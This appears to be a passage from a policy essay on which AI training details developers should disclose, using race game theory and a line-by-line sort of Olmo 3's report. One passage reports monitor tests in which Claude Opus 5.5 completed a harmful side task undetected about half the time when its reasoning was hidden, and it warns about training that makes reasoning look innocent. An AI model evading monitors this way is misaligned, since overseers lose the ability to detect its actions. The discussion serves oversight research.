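OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's hardware and compute, and the same reasons would apply to energy. But by the calculations above, a rival that learns a run's energy learns roughly its compute, and compute alone is among the least useful details for building a model. Where the developer has already published chip-hours, as DeepSeek has, the energy figure reveals almost nothing more. The argument for withholding is stronger for a breakdown of energy by stage, or for an energy figure published with the chip type and compute, since the three together show how efficiently the developer runs its chips.

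The work involved in disclosure is another reason for withholding energy figures. Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* reports that Anthropic, in the filings for its stock market listing, said complying with climate disclosure laws in California, the EU and the UK could take "significant time and resources". This is plausible for a company-wide inventory that covers many suppliers, but it is a weak reason for withholding the energy use of one training run. The developer can calculate that from the run's chip-hours, which it or its cloud company already records, and two overhead factors.

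A developer might also say that its cloud company will not reveal the building's PUE. Based on the range from 1.04 to 1.56, that would leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, and the developer could publish the range.

Companies may worry more about how the figures look. Anthropic acknowledges in its filings that its brand faces scrutiny over environmental harm, and the environmental law group ClientEarth has complained to the United Nations about OpenAI's emissions and what the company discloses about them. But the figures most likely to embarrass a developer are its yearly totals, which include inference and every experiment and would usually be much larger than those for a single model's final run. A developer that published only the final run's figures could therefore make its emissions seem misleadingly low. The Olmo 3 team would have done so if it had left out its experiments,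 which took 82% of its chip-hours.

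## Whether publishing training scale speeds up a race

Publishing a compute total creates what Bostrom calls a signalling hazard if it convinces other developers that they need more chips, or have less time for safety tests, than they had thought. How serious the hazard is depends on how competitors respond when they learn where they stand. Researchers have mostly studied this with game theory, and two related models produce different results.

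### A race that the leader always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

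A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − η if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η is the enmity between teams, and at η = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so μ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, capped at 1. With η = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it chose any more safety, the second team could overtake it by choosing none.

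A team that knows only its own capability cannot tell whether a rival is close behind. It takes risks when its capability is low, because it expects to be losing. A reckless team therefore wins only when every team is weak, which is less common than two teams having similar capability. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity η | μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
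|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Real developers know a good deal about their own capability, so the last two columns are the relevant ones. In the first three rows, making capabilities public raises the risk by between 4 and 15 percentage points. In the last row it lowers the risk by 14 points. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception for cases where enmity and μ are both low. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk with public capabilities in the first row rises from 42% to 67%.

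### Adding luck to the race

In practice a developer that is slightly ahead can still lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the earlier model but made the result partly random. They wrote about two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with AI as one example. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its investment in safety, and the chance that state i beats state j is

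P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−m(k<sub>i</sub> − k<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

Here e is Euler's number and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever either side does. As m grows, the race approaches the 2013 model, in which the better performer always wins.

Decisiveness also determines how much a state gains by reducing safety. Suppose two states have equal capability and the same safety level s. If one reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by m/4 per unit of safety given up, and winning is worth ηs more than losing to a successful rival. But the state would have won half the time anyway, and making those wins riskier loses it 1/2 per unit. The gain and the loss balance when (m/4) × ηs = 1/2, so each tied state chooses s = 2/(mη), capped at 1. The last column of the table applies this rule with η = 0.9.

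| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.5 | Chance of winning for a tied state that cuts its safety by 0.1 | Safety level that tied states choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 62% | 52% | 1 |
| 6 | 95% | 65% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 99% | 73% | 0.22 |

States that know they are tied still take full precautions at m = 1, but accept a 78% chance of disaster at m = 10.

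Learning that a rival is far ahead or far behind has the opposite effect. In the same equations, with m = 10 and a capability lead of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.99 and wins about 90% of the time. The other state still cuts corners, but it seldom wins, and the overall risk is about 9%. Publishing capabilities therefore reduces the risk when rivals are far apart but increases it when they are close.

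The balance between the two effects depends on m. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, where the average gap in capability between the two states is about 0.5. Public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6 and riskier when m was above it. Under the formulas from the 2013 model, the risk at these settings is about 49% whether or not capabilities are public, so that model gives no reason to prefer either. In the basic version of the newer model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests can cause one too, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

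In a plain-language summary of their results, the three researchers write that there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive. They add that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capability results while still investing in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. That observation is weaker evidence now that the same laboratories publish much less. The researchers also warn against relying heavily on any one model, including theirs.

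### How decisive the AI race is

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure. They expect it to be low when a technology is new and nobody knows which approach will work, and high when developers are improving existing technology. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending.

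Today's AI resembles the later period in that developers can use scaling fits to predict what a larger run will achieve, so extra compute brings a fairly reliable gain. But winning looks less decisive, since several companies have competitive models and open-weight developers match leading results within months. A company that loses one round can usually compete in the next, which in the models' terms means enmity is also moderate.

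This could change if developers came to believe that the first company to automate AI research would keep its lead permanently. They would then see both decisiveness and enmity as high, and would act on that belief even if it were wrong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same logistic function for a race between countries, with technological uncertainty σ in place of decisiveness m. Since σ equals 1/m, a developer that becomes ten times more certain about the path to a technology raises m from 1 to 10.

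### What a compute total adds to what rivals know

In these race models, capability covers everything a developer brings to the race before it decides how much care to take, and training compute is only part of that. Compute seems to explain most of the differences in performance at the frontier, so a training total is relevant. But a published total describes a run that is already over, and rivals care about the next one. It also leaves out research compute, so a rival that saw a smaller total for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

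Rivals can also test a model as soon as it is on sale. They know how much compute their own models needed to reach similar scores, so they can probably estimate the new model's training compute more accurately than outside forecasters can. The published figure would still help them decide whether to look for a better method or order more chips.

Announcements about future clusters are a more direct signal, because the clusters a company is building limit what it can train next year. Companies often make these announcements voluntarily, and satellites would reveal the largest sites anyway. Companies advertise their size to attract investors and engineers, and perhaps also to discourage competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as possible attempts by states to deter rivals in the same way.

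If signals of scale do speed up the race, most of the damage probably comes from announcements of new computing clusters. A company that publicises a cluster several times larger than its last one has a weak safety argument for keeping an older model's compute total secret. The argument is stronger for withholding a figure until the model launches, since rivals could otherwise learn about a product they have not yet seen.

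It is much harder to show that rivals react to such announcements. *To regulate or not* (2019) described the public ambitions of companies and governments as evidence that an AI race or "bidding war" had begun. Its researchers used a mathematical model because they did not have enough data. Companies also build clusters because their customers want more computing, so a rise in spending after a rival's announcement doesn't show that the announcement caused it.

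In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) directly observed how people react to a rival, though in a game. They paired 338 participants to race each other. In each round, participants chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. Participants chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they had fallen behind.

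This fits the worry about publishing scale, but the evidence is limited. The researchers found no support for their two planned hypotheses, that players' choices depended on the level of risk and on their attitudes to risk. The findings about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis. The risk also fell on the individual player, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone. Participants could respond to their opponents' choices throughout, so the experiment could not show whether hiding those choices would have made play safer.

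### What developers need to know in order to slow down

Some AI leaders have said that they would slow down if their rivals did too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace development. Amodei publicly called for pacing in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support.

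To slow down together, AI developers would each need to know whether the others were really slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady pace. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research. If that risk is low, the firms race regardless of what they know about each other. If it is high, they can keep to the safe pace even when each learns late what the other is doing. In between, they can keep to it only if each finds out soon enough that the other has gone faster.

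A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the delay before its rival finds out and g is the safe pace as a fraction of top speed. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more attractive. If the safe pace is half of top speed and detection takes six months, the firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work, and its rival cannot erase that lead by racing afterwards.

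In this model, rivals see a new capability only when a firm deploys it, so a compute total published with the finished AI system would come too late to help. Declaring a large run when it starts would shorten the delay. Placing independent evaluators inside the company, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, would also shorten it, and the evaluators could confirm that the company was keeping to an agreed pace without telling its rivals the size of the run.

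More transparency does not always help firms stop racing. In their earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that can stop developing but cannot restart. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. But quick detection tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. When the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, a moderate improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and a larger improvement restores it. A partial disclosure scheme could therefore make coordination harder than either full secrecy or prompt, reliable reporting.

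*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common limit on the share of compute used for capability research might achieve. In its model, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Without a limit, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three accept the best common limit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and 75% from a published scenario and presents them as illustrations, so the size of the effect depends heavily on those assumptions. The effect is much smaller if only one company slows down.

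Enforcing such a limit would require knowing how each company divides its compute between research, safety and customers. The FLOP total for a finished model does not show this. A yearly figure for research compute would come closer, but an auditor would have to verify it, since each company would gain by under-reporting. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race.

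In Gan's model, if every company published all its capability findings immediately, no company could get ahead by working faster, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. By this reasoning, publishing recipes, the details that help rivals most, could also do the most to slow the race. But Gan adds that publication is delayed in practice, that companies keep some research private and that foreign rivals can use the findings. A single company that published its recipe would only help its competitors.

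### How secrecy can speed up a race

Developers that lack information about a rival may overestimate its progress and race harder than the facts justify. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when the United States discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They argue that better information could have prevented a dangerous race.

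Khrushchev's boast was a public announcement of scale, and it did damage because nobody could check it. The story doesn't fully fit the model, though. Under the model, the United States should have relaxed once it knew it had a tenfold lead, but by 1965 it had built more than 1,000 missiles. Better information in 1957 might have prevented the panic, but learning of the lead later did not stop the programme once it was under way.

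Other cases suggest that disclosure can speed up a race and secrecy can avoid one. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and gave its own a low priority. The launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their model, so the examples show that each effect can occur but not how often.

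AI developers could make similar mistakes. A competitor trying to match GPT-4.5's training compute would need more than 60 times as much if it believed the highest outside estimate rather than the lowest. Leading laboratories can probably estimate the figure more accurately, because they can compare GPT-4.5 with their own models. Governments, investors and smaller developers have less to compare it with, and their fears also influence how much money goes into AI.

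*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race is likely to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. It also warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If so, secrecy and racing could reinforce each other, because officials who cannot see a rival's progress may assume they are far behind.

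### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two views make different predictions about what rivals believe before a figure comes out and what they do afterwards.

| Observation | If publishing scale speeds up the race | If secrecy speeds up the race |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' private estimates before publication | Usually too low | Usually too high |
| Rivals' chip orders after publication | Rise, especially when the figure is close to their own | Fall or stay level |
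| Rivals' time for safety tests before their next release | Shorter | Longer or unchanged |
| Players' choices in a race game when they cannot see their opponent's position | Safer | Riskier |

The first observation would be the most useful, and it could be made without publishing anything. A regulator that held several developers' compute figures in confidence could ask each company to estimate its rivals' totals, then compare the estimates with the real numbers. If the estimates were accurate to within about 30%, publication would make little difference to the race in either direction. If they were mostly too high, publishing the totals would probably calm rivals. Companies might guess strategically if they knew how the regulator would use their answers, so estimates from internal planning documents written before the request would be better evidence.

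Chip orders and testing times are harder to interpret because many other things affect them. A researcher could compare disclosures that surprised rivals with ones that confirmed their estimates, since only the surprises should change behaviour. The sample would be small because few developers publish totals.

Someone could run the last test soon by repeating Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment with half the pairs unable to see each other's progress. The experiment could also vary how often the player in front wins, to test the claim on which the two race models differ most, that publishing capabilities becomes dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. However, volunteers playing for small sums are a poor substitute for companies spending billions.

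## Sorting a whole technical report, line by line

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), comes with more published detail than almost any other language model. Ai2 released the weights, training data, code, logs and intermediate versions, and its technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), explains how the team made the models. A reviewer can therefore apply the hazard questions and the accountability test to every line of the report, then compare the results with what Anthropic has published about Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models on sale in autumn 2026.

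### What Ai2 disclosed

The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters. Training and evaluating its first reasoning version took 1,024 H100 chips about 56 days, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 977,000 of those chip-hours and, by the token formula, 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a tenth of the EU threshold. In a separate study, Morrison and colleagues estimate that the final runs for the whole family used 1,947 MWh.

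The figures are detailed enough to check against each other. Ettinger and colleagues give a training speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 780,000 chip-hours, a fifth less than the actual time. They explain that the actual time includes time lost to crashes and other engineering problems.

Ai2 released both the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text it had collected and the 5.9-trillion-token mix it drew from them, so anyone can work out each source's share. One unusual source is a set of academic PDFs that the team converted to plain text, including 22.3 million documents longer than 8,000 tokens.

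The architecture and most hyperparameters follow Ai2's previous model, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* described in January 2025. The main change is that, in three of every four layers, each token attends only to the previous 4,096 tokens. Ai2 also released its reinforcement learning tasks and software, and a tool that searches training data for test questions.

### The sort

The hazard ratings assume that a frontier developer publishes the same line about its newest model on launch day, and that the reader is a rival company with similar compute. Hazard is low if the line would save that rival a few days at most, medium if weeks, and high if months. Accountability is low if few decisions depend on the line, medium if it helps someone decide alongside other information, and high if it can change someone's decision by itself.

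The developer publishes a line if its hazard is low. If the hazard is higher and someone outside needs the line, the developer restricts it to those who need it, such as regulators or auditors. If the hazard is higher and few people need the line, the developer keeps it private. These ratings are judgements, and another reviewer could reasonably move several of them by one step.

| Line in the Olmo 3 disclosures | Hazard | Accountability | Reason | Result |
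|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Low | High | Decides which laws apply and teaches a rival little | Publish |
| Tokens: 5.5 trillion | Medium | Medium | Gives away the model's size to anyone who knows the compute | Publish a range |
| Parameters: 32 billion | Medium | Medium | Shows how the developer split its compute | Restrict |
| Hardware: 1,024 H100s for 56 days | Low | Medium | Lets a regulator check the compute | Publish |
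| Energy: 1,947 MWh | Low | Medium | Reveals little more than the compute does | Publish |
| Source list | Medium | High | Authors need it, and only the obscure sources help a rival | Publish the main sources and answer requests about the rest |
| Mixture shares | High | Medium | Replace a long search, but auditors need them to check for bias | Restrict |
| Filters | High | Medium | Work on any collection of web text | Restrict, but publish the hazardous subjects removed |
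| Architecture: the attention pattern | Medium | Low | Saves a rival some tests and informs few outside decisions | Keep |
| Hyperparameters: learning rates and batch sizes | Medium | Low | Save part of a search | Keep |
| Reinforcement learning: tasks, graders and update rule | High | Medium | Tasks and graders take months to build | Restrict, but publish whether graders saw the model's reasoning |
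| Test contamination | Low | High | Changes how far to trust the scores | Publish |

The hyperparameter rating is the least certain. During post-training, Ai2 tried four learning rates for the stage in which the model imitates example answers. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four took about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour. A reader who knew the best rate could skip three trials and save $55,000, about 2% of the $2.75 million. If every setting saved so little, the hazard would be low and the developer could publish all of them. The table rates them medium because a frontier run costs far more and because reinforcement learning settings are harder to predict. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of reinforcement learning is less developed, so they have to run several experiments to find good values.

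Publishing only part of a setting can also mislead. The 32-billion-parameter model's peak learning rate was twice that of the 7-billion-parameter model, the opposite of what its developers would have expected. They explain that its batch was also twice as large, at 8 million tokens. A rival who copied only the learning rate could get a worse result than one who had never seen it.

Mixture shares earn a high rating because a rival would need many trials to find them, even though each trial is cheap. Ai2's largest data experiments trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which would cost less than $1,000. Models this small score no better than chance on many tests, so the team had to work out which tests would show a real difference between mixtures. It grouped similar tests using 23,000 scores from 70 existing models, and it switched to a finer measure, the probability a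 model gives to the correct answer. Ai2 published the resulting set of tests. This could help a rival search for its own mixture as much as seeing Ai2's would, although few reviewers would think to list a set of tests as part of the recipe.

Ettinger and colleagues cite studies suggesting that, when test questions have leaked into earlier training data, rewarding a model for the wrong things can improve its scores as much as rewarding correct answers. An outsider who did not know about the leak could credit the reinforcement learning method with a gain it did not produce. For one set of experiments, Ai2 therefore removed from the reinforcement learning data material that also appeared in the earlier training data.

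### Claude Opus 5.5 on the same lines

Judging by its executive summary, which covers tests on weapons, hacking and work as an agent, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 deals mainly with what the model can do and how safely it behaves. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) condenses the card and adds a few sentences on how it trained the model. The next table uses the hub entry, so "nothing" means only that this entry lacks the detail. The card is much longer and may include it.

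| Line | Result of the sort | Hub entry for Opus 5.5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Publish | Nothing | Less open than the sort |
| Tokens | Publish a range | Nothing | Less open |
| Hardware | Publish | Nothing | Less open |
| Energy | Publish | Nothing | Less open |
| Source list | Publish the main sources | Five kinds of source, without names | Less open |
| Test contamination | Publish | A pointer to the card's section on capabilities | Depends on the card |
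| Filters | Restrict, but publish the hazardous subjects removed | Names two methods, deduplication and classification | Less open on the subjects |
| Reinforcement learning | Restrict, but publish whether graders saw the reasoning | "Substantial post-training" towards the values in Anthropic's constitution | Less open on the reasoning |
| Parameters and mixture shares | Restrict | Nothing | Agrees |
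| Architecture and hyperparameters | Keep | Nothing | Agrees |

The hub entry discloses no more than the sort would allow on any line. Only Ai2 was more open than the sort recommends, publishing six lines that a frontier developer would be expected to restrict or keep private.

Anthropic has become less open about hardware. Its hub entry for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its computing suppliers and gives the month of the model's knowledge cutoff. The Opus 5.5 entry omits both. The names of three cloud companies would not help anyone build a model, but a regulator could ask those companies to confirm chip-hours. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Opus 5 as undisclosed, so Anthropic had already adopted most of this pattern of nondisclosure by July.

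Any agreement in the table covers only what the public can see. The sort also requires the developer to give restricted lines to people who need them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested the model before release. Testing a model does not require seeing its mixture shares or reinforcement learning tasks, so a reader cannot tell whether either organisation saw them. The EU's AI Office can request some of these lines in confidence.

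The missing answer about reasoning matters most, because Anthropic relies on that reasoning as safety evidence. Anthropic tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. It reports that monitors almost always caught Opus 5.5 when they could read its reasoning, but that the model succeeded 49% of the time on one test when its reasoning was hidden. The high catch rate is reassuring only if training did not teach the model to keep its reasoning looking innocent. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought. The Opus 5.5 hub entry has no such statement, and adding one would not hurt Anthropic competitively.

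European law has made leading developers somewhat more open about their training data since January 2026, when a search found no training summaries from Anthropic or OpenAI. In July, Anthropic updated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a scorecard from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gives that summary 36% for transparency on public datasets and 35% on private ones. For scraped websites, it gives 65% for transparency but only 24% for usefulness.

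In its summary for GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a token range by ticking the box for more than 10 trillion text tokens. If OpenAI also disclosed a compute total of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a rival could calculate only that the model had fewer than 1.7 trillion active parameters. With the exact token count, the rival could estimate the number of active parameters closely.

### Which lines move when the assumptions change

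The table below changes one assumption at a time. The last column assumes that a small lead would decide the race and that the leading developers are close together.

| Line | Starting assumptions | Reader is a small team | Developer is a year behind | Race is decisive and close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, hardware, energy | Publish | Publish | Publish | Restrict for some months |
| Tokens | Publish a range | Publish | Publish | Publish a range |
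| Parameters | Restrict | Publish | Publish | Restrict |
| Source list | Publish the main sources | Publish | Publish | Publish the main sources |
| Mixture shares | Restrict | Publish | Publish | Restrict |
| Filters | Restrict | Restrict | Publish, except lists of hazardous documents | Restrict |
| Architecture | Keep | Publish | Publish | Keep |
| Hyperparameters | Keep | Publish those for pre-training | Publish | Keep |
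| Reinforcement learning | Restrict | Restrict | Publish, except tasks that teach dangerous skills | Restrict |
| Test contamination | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |

If the feared reader is a state laboratory that has chips but few experienced engineers, every result stays the same as in the first column, but the ratings for architecture and hyperparameters rise from medium to high, especially if the developer would publish them with tested code. Ai2's team had trained several earlier models, yet it lost a fifth of its pre-training time to crashes and other problems, and at least one day of a five-day reinforcement learning run to instability. A new team would probably lose more, so Ai2's code and logs would save it more time than they would save an established company.

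A small team cannot pay for a frontier pre-training run, so most pre-training details are harmless in its hands. But a well-funded small team can afford reinforcement learning on a downloaded model. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A library of tasks and graders would therefore be useful to such a team. So would a list of documents that a filter removed as dangerous, which the team could read for free.

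Withholding every line in the table would not stop someone from copying the model by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic treats this as a separate problem. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), the company now prevents API customers with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 from editing the earlier part of a conversation with Opus 5.5. Anthropic says this makes large-scale distillation harder.

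The developer's distance from the frontier changes more results than any other assumption. Leading companies have probably found something at least as good as most methods that a developer a year behind could publish. Ai2 is roughly in this position, though it hopes to do better. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* argues that fully open models need to compete on performance and not merely replicate models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Olmo 3.1 Think, from the longer reinforcement learning run, scored 78% on a 2025 mathematics competition and 58% on a test of graduate-level science. Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size scored 71% and 67%. A company that wanted a strong model of this size could have downloaded Qwen 3, whose weights are public. By this sorting, Ai2 was right to publish almost everything, but its example does not show that a frontier developer could do the same at equally low risk.

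In a close and decisive race, the lines that otherwise seem safest become more hazardous to publish, because rivals in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities. A developer that believed it was in such a race could withhold its compute total for a few months while still reporting it to regulators. It would also have to withhold its hardware and energy figures, since a rival could calculate compute from either. Evidence that the current race is so decisive is weak, and a developer can easily persuade itself that the race is decisive, so an outside body should judge whether the exception applies.

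Only two details, test contamination and whether graders saw the model's reasoning, get the same result under every assumption. A developer unsure which readers to worry about could publish both immediately.

### Four errors in sorting

**Rating lines singly when they combine.** This error appears as a list of low ratings with no note of what a reader could calculate from the whole list. Olmo 3 has an easily overlooked example. In a passage about engineering efficiency, Ettinger and colleagues report that training ran at 1,960 tokens per second per chip and used about 41% of the chips' peak speed. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so the token formula gives

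0.41 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> / (6 × 1,960) ≈ 34 billion parameters.

The true number is 32 billion. The same calculation gives about 9 billion for the 7-billion-parameter model because it ignores some of the computation in attention. A developer that withheld its parameter count but published this sentence about efficiency would still have disclosed the count.

**A reviewer can mistake "confidential" for "hazardous"** by giving "proprietary" as the reason for withholding a line, without naming a reader or estimating what that reader would save. Anthropic's hub entry calls Opus 5.5's data a "proprietary mix", which shows that the company regards the mix as its property but gives no reason to think that naming the main sources would be dangerous. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake, since a reading list of public papers on making a pathogen more contagious can be hazardous without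 being confidential. The reviewer can avoid both mistakes by completing the sentence "A reader with ... would save ..." for each line. If the only harm from publishing a line would be a legal claim or an embarrassing headline, the concern is commercial and the hazard rating should be low.

**Asking for a detail nobody can check.** This error produces answers that would look the same whether or not they were true. Almost any developer could say that it used "deduplication and classification". On public datasets, the AI Accountability Lab's scorecard gives Anthropic's summary 18% for completeness but 100% for correctness, perhaps because a short answer contains little that an outsider could contradict. Ai2's disclosures are easier to check because anyone can run its search tool on the released data. According to Ai2 (2025), its OlmoTrace feature also finds the training documents that contain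 text matching a model's answer. Frontier developers will rarely release their data, but a regulator can ask questions whose answers an auditor could test. Instead of "Did you remove test questions?", it could ask how many of 500 named questions the developer found, and have the auditor search for 50 of them.

**Never revising a rating as its shelf life ends** is an error that shows up as a rating without a date. A developer that restricted a method in September 2026 because it gave an eight-month lead should review the decision in May 2027. Companies already have a place to record such changes. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a February 2026 correction of a reported score from 70.7% to 70.6%, and it could also record the date on which a withheld line became public.

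Ratings can also rise. Ai2 ran reinforcement learning for an extra 21 days with a recipe it had already released, and this produced a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. Other teams can run the same recipe for longer as chips become cheaper. A reviewer rating a reinforcement learning method should consider what it could do with several times the developer's compute, because the method will already be public by the time the rating proves too low.
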